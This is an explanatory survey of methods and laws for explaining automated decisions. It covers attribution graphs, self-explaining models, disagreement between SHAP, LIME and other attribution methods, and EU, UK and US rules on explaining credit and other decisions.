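Because the attention is held fixed, a graph also can't show why the model attended to one word and ignored another. Kamath and colleagues addressed this later in 2025 in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which assigns credit to pairs of features because the attention from one word to another depends on products of features at the two positions. No single feature has a fixed effect on attention, for the same reason that a clean payment record had no fixed value in the product score.

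### Models trained to explain themselves

Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to get explanations with less work by training models to give them in words. They first ran experiments on a model to find the right answers, then fine-tuned a copy of it to predict those answers. The copies learned to answer three kinds of question.

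The experiments covered three questions. The first was what an internal feature responds to. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for example, a good description is "city names". The second was what happens when researchers replace part of the model's internal activity on one prompt with activity from another. For example, they could put some of the activity for "Rome" into a sentence about the capital of France. The third was how the answer would change without part of the prompt. For this, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and asked what the model would have answered without it.

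On the last two tasks, the researchers compared a trained copy of the model Qwen3-8B with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, that had the same training. Both had to predict how Qwen3-8B would behave. These are the shares of fully correct answers:

| Explainer | Replacing internal activity | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

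Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, because a copy of the model learned to explain it better than a different model did. The advantage was smaller for descriptions of features in Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model rated how close each description was to a reference description. The trained copy scored 76 out of 100, Qwen3-8B scored 70, and looking up the most similar known feature scored 59. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77, so similar internals seem to be enough to gain the advantage. The trained copy also isn't quite explaining itself, because fine-tuning changes the copy but not the model it describes.

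The hint task comes closest to an applicant's question about what made the difference. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 9% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing the hint changed about half of the answers. Training corrected most of this error, but about one prediction in six was still wrong, whereas deleting the hint and rerunning the model always shows whether the answer changes. Each prediction concerns one question with one hint, so the model learned to answer many specific questions. The researchers did not ask it how much hints matter in general.

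Trained explanations are more useful when the experiment takes a lot of compute. The copy of Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores for describing features with only 0.8% of the training data. Li and colleagues still recommend checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

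## What practitioners report and what the law requires

Technology and financial companies employ data scientists to explain what their models do. Most of these data scientists use ready-made attribution software such as SHAP and LIME, often running several methods on the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often the results conflict and what data scientists do when that happens. The study is still the usual reference on the subject.

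### How data scientists recognize a disagreement

The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to understand a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, because LIME reports the weights of a linear formula and SHAP reports shares of a total. The data scientists looked instead at whether the methods picked the same top features, usually the first five to ten, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

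Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $A$ and $B$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same direction in both, and signed rank agreement requires both conditions. The other two measures do not use the cut-off at $k$ and compare the order of any features the user cares about. One calculates a rank correlation, and the other calculates the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both lists.

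Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision, with a plus for features that raised the applicant's score and a minus for those that lowered it:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment record (−) | Payment record (−) |
| 2 | Income (+) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Loan amount (−) | Years employed (+) |
| 4 | Years employed (+) | Age (−) |
| 5 | Age (−) | Loan amount (−) |

The methods share three of their top four features, so feature agreement is 75%. Rank agreement is 50%, because years employed changes position, and sign agreement is also 50%, because income changes direction. Only the payment record matches in both position and direction, so signed rank agreement is 25%. Over all five features, the methods put 8 of the 10 pairs in the same order, and their rank correlation is 0.7. An analyst could therefore call these explanations fairly similar or very different, depending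 on the measure.

### How often the methods disagreed

The researchers applied six attribution methods to models trained on four data sets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features instead of 7. For news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods had the same word at the same rank in less than 10% of the top 11 positions. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being scored. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but two other methods had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

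Too little computing time can't explain much of this. The researchers ran each sampling method until more samples made little difference. For COMPAS, they used all 128 combinations of the seven features, which gives exact Shapley values.

The pattern of agreement suggests a better explanation. The plain gradient (the slope of the output at the case) agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case. Integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. But neither of the first two agreed with either of the last two. The slope measures how fast the output changes with a feature, while multiplying it by the feature's value gives something closer to a contribution measured from zero.

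Even the additive score, 3 × income + 2 × years employed, produces this disagreement. The slopes are 3 and 2, so income ranks first. But for an applicant who earns £40,000 and has ten years in his job, multiplying the slopes by his values, with income in units of £10,000, gives 12 and 20, so years employed ranks first. Both rankings are correct, so asking which one to believe would reveal nothing about the lender's model.

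Sarpong and Commey think most reported disagreements are of this kind. They recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then that they use the same baseline and the same way of filling in missing inputs, and then how much error comes from approximation. An analyst should report a real disagreement only if the methods still conflict after these checks. This seems the right order, although few of the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study worked that way.

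### What they did about it

In the second half of the study, 25 people took an online survey: 13 graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and 12 people who worked in industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. In 68% of their answers, they judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw any disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on, or that it depended. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, but chose the gradient multiplied by the feature's value in only 7%.

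A third of their reasons concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another 32% were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Relying on intuition is risky when checking a model, because if the model gives weight to something absurd, the accurate explanation will look wrong and the inaccurate one may look sensible.

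Of the 19 practitioners who answered the survey's question about their own work, 14 had met such disagreements. Seven of the 14 used a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to settle the matter ("no clear answer to me", one wrote). Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. Krishna and colleagues' often-quoted figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore comes from 12 of 14 people. It is good evidence that the problem exists, but the sample is too small to show reliably how common it is.

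### Surveys and user studies since then

A survey from 2026 found similar habits. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had explained a model. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, used by 24 of them, but they named 16 different attribution techniques. These were some of their other answers (they could choose more than one):

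| Answer | People, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented | 18 |
| Chose it because it was popular | 16 |
| Chose it because of rigorous research behind it | 10 |
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Did not check faithfulness to the model, or assumed it | 8 |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 15 |
| Found it hard to explain the results to end users | 15 |
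| Wanted the explanation for regulatory compliance | 3 |

Even so, 26 of the 34 said that the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who find explanations useful may be more likely to answer such a survey, and that practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. Many of the 34 also used explanations to debug a model or find patterns in data. An attribution can be a helpful hint for these tasks even if it would be a poor explanation to give a refused applicant.

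Academic research may not be helping practitioners choose. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve, and 11% as including a user study. These percentages are approximate, since the language model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25.

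People may also prefer an explanation that suits their question less well. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), diagnostic experts found arguments built from attributions easier to understand than counterfactual ones. Counterfactuals naturally answer "What would have changed the decision?", but the experts had to evaluate a diagnosis, and a patient can't change most of her symptoms. A loan applicant may have other preferences. These ratings also don't show whether an explanation accurately describes the model.

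*XALIGN* (2026) is more hopeful about disagreement, treating it as a source of insight into the model and calling for visual tools to compare explanations. Disagreement can provide that insight when the analyst knows what each method computes. GRANITE, for example, uses the gap between two known measures to locate interactions. A data scientist who just picks a favourite method loses this information.

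### The European debate over explanations before and after a decision

Data scientists can choose what kind of explanation to give their managers, but the law sometimes requires a particular kind. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a decision about them without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers soon disagreed about whether this meant the logic of the system or the reasons for the person's own result.

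Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued for the narrower reading in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general, including its criteria and decision trees, from explanations of a specific decision, including the weight each feature had in that case. They also distinguished explanations given before a decision (ex ante) from those given after it (ex post). They held that an ex post explanation can cover either the system or the decision, but that an ex ante explanation can cover only the system, because there is no decision yet to explain.

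Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR make companies provide the information around the time they collect the data, which is usually before any decision. Article 15 gives people a right to ask for it later but uses the same wording, so Wachter and colleagues gave it the same meaning. The GDPR does mention an explanation of "the decision reached", but only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which isn't binding by itself. The binding list of safeguards in Article 22 includes the right to contest a decision but doesn't mention explanations.

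Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, usually not a programmer, and should help her use her other rights. She can hardly contest a refusal without some idea of why it happened. They also rejected the sharp distinction between systems and decisions, because a full account of a model, combined with a person's data, is enough to work out the decision about her.

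On that last point, Selbst and Powles are right about what is possible, because a lender can run its model on a complete form at any time. But companies rarely provide a full account of their models. If a company offers only a general list of important factors, the applicant can't work out her own result, so Wachter and colleagues' distinction still matters to her.

### The Court of Justice on a person's own case

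The EU's Court of Justice took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, although the profile behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay.

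CK would have learned little from being told that the inputs were weighted equally, even if that were true. She would also have needed her own values for those inputs and something to compare them with.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK more information, and another court in Vienna had to decide what that information was. Its expert proposed a minimum of four items: the personal data the company used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also proposed giving her a list of scores computed by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the four items. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the GDPR.

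The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives a person a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced for her. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

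So the right covers both the general method and the person's own case. A generic account of credit scoring wouldn't be enough, because the explanation must cover what the company did with CK's data. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the actual profile differed from the result it had reported to her. Like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned from the purpose of the right. People must understand the reasons for a decision before they can express their view or contest it. The Court supported this with recital 71, which Wachter and colleagues had considered too weak to create such a right.

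The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, so the judgment doesn't require Shapley values or any other attribution. Such an explanation is a counterfactual, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Russell later in 2017. A company that gives one would still have to choose the changes carefully, because varying one input at a time misses cases where the result changes only if two inputs change together.

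The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give them to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. An official who receives the formula can rerun it on the person's data to check the explanation, even if the person never sees the formula.

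#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds another right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask an organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the organization relied on one of several kinds of high-risk system, including those for credit scoring and hiring, and the decision significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation covers a particular decision after it has been made. The right also extends to decisions that a human makes with the system's help, which the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not cover.

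The right's start date is less clear. The Act originally set 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law has postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its formal date may not have moved. But in practice, people will probably find it hard to use the right before the rules on high-risk systems apply.

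### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain individual decisions long before the GDPR. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant scored too low or didn't meet its internal standards.

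Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders must name the factors they actually scored, even if an applicant may not see how a factor such as the age of her car relates to credit. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short. An applicant can therefore receive a correct list of reasons and still not know what to change, or by how much.

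To pick the reasons, a lender may compare the applicant with people who barely passed or with all applicants, and the choice can change the order of the reasons. The commentary also allows other methods that give substantially similar results. A lender could choose one of these comparisons in advance and apply it consistently, but it needs the applicant's form before it can name the reasons that apply to her.

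Both comparisons assume a traditional scorecard, which gives the applicant points for each factor. The additive score works this way, but the product score doesn't, so a lender with a model like the product score has to use an attribution method to create the points. Compared with an applicant who scored 70, the applicant who has neither advantage gets a Shapley value of −25 for her payment record and −25 for her income. Her letter would correctly give both as reasons. But the lender wouldn't have to tell her that she needs to fix both, and if she improved only her payment record and reapplied, she would be refused again.

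#### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In 2022, it stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use algorithms too complex for them to understand fully. In 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form when that wasn't the actual reason. In Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), lawyers complained that the second circular showed the bureau's "overt suspicion towards AI and machine learning".

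Neither circular is still in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). It explained that it now issues guidance only when doing so is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that companies had no strong interest in keeping non-binding guidance. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and planned to review which documents to keep.

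Lenders with complex models must still give specific and accurate reasons after the notice, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center points out in its summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau didn't dispute the content of any of the documents. But lenders now have less official guidance on how to give those reasons and less cause to expect federal enforcement.

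The CFPB may have replaced the withdrawn circular. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, it issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, which again holds lenders responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons when they use machine learning. The description is very close to that of the withdrawn circular, 2022-03, so it would be sensible to confirm the report with the CFPB before relying on it.

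### The British regulator's checklist

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Its data protection regulator, the ICO, has published guidance on explaining AI decisions that is more technically detailed than the European or American rules. The guidance's checklist for organizations includes global and local explanations of variable importance and interaction effects, and counterfactual tools for individual cases.

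This checklist fits the mathematics better than a request for importance alone. A lender with the product score could meet it by reporting the average value of a clean record and its value at each level of income. But the guidance doesn't specify which baseline or attribution method to use, so two organizations could follow it and report different local figures for the same model.

The ICO also wants organizations to avoid some of these difficulties by choosing simpler models. For data about people's behaviour or social circumstances, it advises them to prioritize interpretable models and avoid opaque ones, because of the risk of discrimination. It regards linear models, generalized additive models and decision trees as broadly interpretable, though even these can be hard to follow when they have many inputs. Organizations that use an opaque model should tell people that explanation tools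 won't fully explain it. They should also record each update to a model and how it affects the outputs, which is useful because retraining can change which of two similar inputs appears more important.

The guidance isn't legally binding and dates from 2020. Parliament has since changed the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so an organization should check whether the ICO has revised the guidance before following it. The recommendation to report interactions doesn't depend on the details of those rules.

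### Terms listed in advance and terms named later

All these duties depend on a company being able to answer questions about a case in words that people use, such as age or income. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued in 2017 that this is usually feasible, because the legal question is how certain factors affected an outcome, which a company can find out by varying the inputs. The company doesn't have to understand every step inside the system, just as a court doesn't have to trace the signals in a witness's brain.

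They require such an explanation to be local, meaning that it concerns the decision in question, and to predict correctly what would happen in similar cases. If a bank says that income was the deciding factor, an applicant whose income rises should expect a different answer. An explanation of a frail, elderly patient's treatment should also apply to someone equally old and slightly less frail, but it needn't apply to a young cancer patient. A regulator can measure how often a system's explanations predict correctly and could require a certain success rate instead of perfection.

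The main difficulty is connecting a system's inputs to the terms an explanation uses. A loan form already has a box for income, but a security camera supplies only pixels. To find out whether a face-recognition system treats men and women differently, someone has to connect the pixels with gender and then produce a second face that is identical except for gender. If lawmakers list the relevant terms in advance, Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect that developers can do this by training the system on labelled examples of each term.

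Lawsuits are harder because the parties often learn which factors matter only after the decision. They can then ask a human decision-maker about a new factor. A doctor whose patient sues can explain her diagnosis even if she wrote nothing down, although people's explanations of their decisions are often inaccurate. Explaining how a new factor affected a system's decision requires suitable data. For example, a company that never recorded its customers' ages can't tell which of the system's inputs stand in for age.

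A company may therefore have to collect data on race to show that its system doesn't discriminate by race. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept this awkward result, provided that the law restricts the data to testing. They also want companies to store the inputs to each decision so that someone can reconstruct the decision later. When a necessary term is still missing, they suggest that the parties agree on a substitute or that the developer quickly trains the system to recognize the term. Courts also have older remedies for missing records, such as drawing conclusions against the party that should have kept them.

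Language models have weakened part of this argument. An investigator can think of a new factor long after a decision, add it to the stored prompt in plain words and run the model again, without labelled examples. Arcuschin and colleagues tested the effect of religion on loan decisions in a similar way. But the investigator needs the full prompt and the same version of the model, and many factors are hard to change because they are reflected throughout a text. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute, because its explanation may omit the factor that changed the answer.

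### The case for general disclosure

Explanations of single decisions come too late for someone who is still choosing where to apply. If an applicant with recent missed payments knows that a lender refuses everyone who has them, she can skip that lender. She may also protect her credit, because new applications count in FICO scores. A right to an explanation that begins only after a refusal also doesn't help people who never apply because they wrongly expect to be refused.

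The GDPR addresses this need by requiring companies to provide information about a system's logic both when they collect data and on request. Other areas of law put even more weight on the general explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that an American public agency must publicly explain a new policy when it adopts it, but courts then usually defer to the agency's individual decisions unless they are arbitrary. This lets people debate the policy before it affects anyone. It works best when the policy is a rule that the public can read and apply, and a ranking of important factors is not such a rule.

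A lender could also combine the two kinds of explanation by letting people enter their details and see a provisional result for their complete case before they formally apply. The lender might object that people would use the tool to game the model or copy it. Publishing only general factors reduces that risk but tells each applicant less about her own chances.

Auditors need general information for a different reason. Some kinds of discrimination show up only across many decisions. In Gao and colleagues' hiring experiment, for example, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, but this was clear only over thousands of pairs of applicants, and any single pair could have misled an auditor. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that good overall results can justify trusting a system without an explanation, as when an automatic landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots.

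Evidence of a general pattern can't determine what happened to one person. A lender that approves more men than women with similar finances may still have refused a particular woman for reasons unrelated to her sex. American courts deal with this partly by shifting the burden to the decision-maker. In jury selection, employment and housing cases, statistical evidence that a process disproportionately excludes a race or gender can be enough to require an explanation.

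The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, describes a federal credit rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. None of the three main changes that Cooley lists concerns the reasons lenders must give for refusals. A refused applicant can therefore still ask for the reasons in her own case, but a disparity across thousands of applicants is no longer enough to establish a violation of Regulation B.
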